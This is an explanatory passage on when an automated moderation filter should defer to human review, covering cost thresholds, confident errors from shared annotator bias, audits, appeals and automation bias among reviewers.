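
In general, the system should defer to a person when its estimated chance of error exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs 1 and an error costs 10, that threshold is 10%. At an estimated 4% chance of error, deciding costs 0.4 on average, which is less than a review, so the system should go ahead. At 30% it costs 3, so a person should review the case. If the decision could close someone's business account and an error costs 100, the threshold falls to 1%.

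If reviewers are themselves wrong with probability h, a review costs 1 + 10h on average, and the system should defer only when its estimated chance of error, e, is above 10% + h. With reviewers who are wrong 15% of the time, that threshold is 25%. In a yes-or-no decision, a system that picks the likelier answer never estimates its chance of error above 50%, so it should never defer to reviewers who are wrong 40% of the time or more.

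### Confident and wrong

Chow's rule works if e is the real chance of error, but a system that learned from labels estimates the chance that an annotator would disagree with it.

If 95% of annotators in the "muppet" example take the word for an insult, the trained model gives a harmless "muppet" post a 95% chance of being rude. Its estimated chance of error is then 5%, which is below the 10% threshold, so the filter flags the post without human review. If the developers trained the model on majority votes of three, the estimated chance that the post is rude rises to over 99%.

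For 1,000 such posts, the system estimates that its errors will cost 500. The actual cost is 10,000, because the system gets every post wrong. Sending all the posts to people who know the word would have cost 1,000.

The filter sends reviewers the posts that split the annotators, such as those with a swear word that 80% call rude and 20% don't. Reviewers therefore spend their time on cases that people already knew were contentious, and never see those where nearly everyone made the same mistake.

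A stricter threshold doesn't solve this. If the filter deferred at 3%, it would send the "muppet" posts to reviewers. But if the reviewers come from the same population as the annotators, 95% of them will also call the posts rude. The platform would pay 1 for each review and still bear an average error cost of 9.5.

### Audits, adjudicators and appeals

To find errors of this kind, a platform has to check a random sample of the decisions that the system was sure about, because it can't use the system's confidence to choose which ones to check. If 1% of the automatic decisions are confident mistakes, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

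An audit catches a mistake only if the auditor recognises it. Auditors who share the annotators' blind spot would spot only one "muppet" error in 20, so the platform would need a sample of about 6,000 for the same 95% chance of catching one. The auditors should therefore be independent adjudicators with knowledge that the annotators lacked, like the people who relabel a data set to test it for shared errors. Changing the auditors from time to time also helps, in case they have blind spots of their own.

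Appeals draw on a different source of knowledge, the person who wrote the post. Someone who wrote an affectionate "muppet" post knows it was affectionate and has a reason to say so. But winning an appeal corrects the system only if the platform changes what the system learned from, as the police cartoon case showed.

How the platform makes that change affects how quickly the model is corrected. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 labels for "muppet" posts, 950 of them "rude". If the platform adds one corrected label for each successful appeal, the model's estimated chance of error passes 10% after 56 successful appeals, and the filter starts sending these posts to people. "Acceptable" becomes the more likely label only after more than 900. If the platform instead treats the first few successful appeals as a sign that the old labels may be wrong, and has British readers relabel all 1,000,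 it can correct the model in one round of training.

Appeals are also biased, because they come mostly from people whose posts the platform removed and seldom from people who faced abuse that it missed. A filter trained only on appeals would become steadily more lenient, so the audits should also sample posts that the filter left up.

Wisniak thinks language models are more promising for this part of the work than for removing posts. They could tell each user specifically what the platform objected to and how to appeal. They are less suitable for deciding the appeal if they learned from the same labels as the filter, because they would probably uphold its mistakes.

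### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

All of this assumes that people who review a system's decisions use their own judgement. Moor warned in 1979 that users might accept a computer's output too uncritically, and later experiments support the warning.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans. Each scan came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, but the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was correct only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

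Reviewers in real workplaces don't always defer to a system's wrong recommendations. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff used a computed risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They also had other information about the family, which probably helped them notice that something was wrong.

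Facebook's reviewers let the Megyn Kelly hoax through, while those who handled appeals over the Colombian cartoon nearly always overruled the software. In those appeals, however, a user had already told them that something might be wrong. Wisniak warns that a moderator who asks a language model for background on an unfamiliar claim may get a detailed but entirely invented account and base the decision on it.

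A reviewer's approval can therefore add less protection than it appears to. If software is wrong in 5% of its removals and reviewers catch a fifth of those mistakes, 4% of the removals are still wrong after a person has reviewed every one. Reviewers can also make things worse by overruling correct decisions. Moor imagined computer-driven cars that were much safer than human drivers but crashed more often when passengers took over, and argued that it could then be right to stop passengers from taking over.

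A platform can test which of these effects it has. It can slip posts with well-established answers into the reviewers' queue, some with a wrong machine verdict attached, and count how often reviewers correct the wrong verdicts and overturn the right ones. For a random share of cases, it can also hide the verdict until the reviewer has recorded a decision. If reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes when they judge first and 20% when they see the verdict first, showing the verdict first is making them miss mistakes they would otherwise catch.
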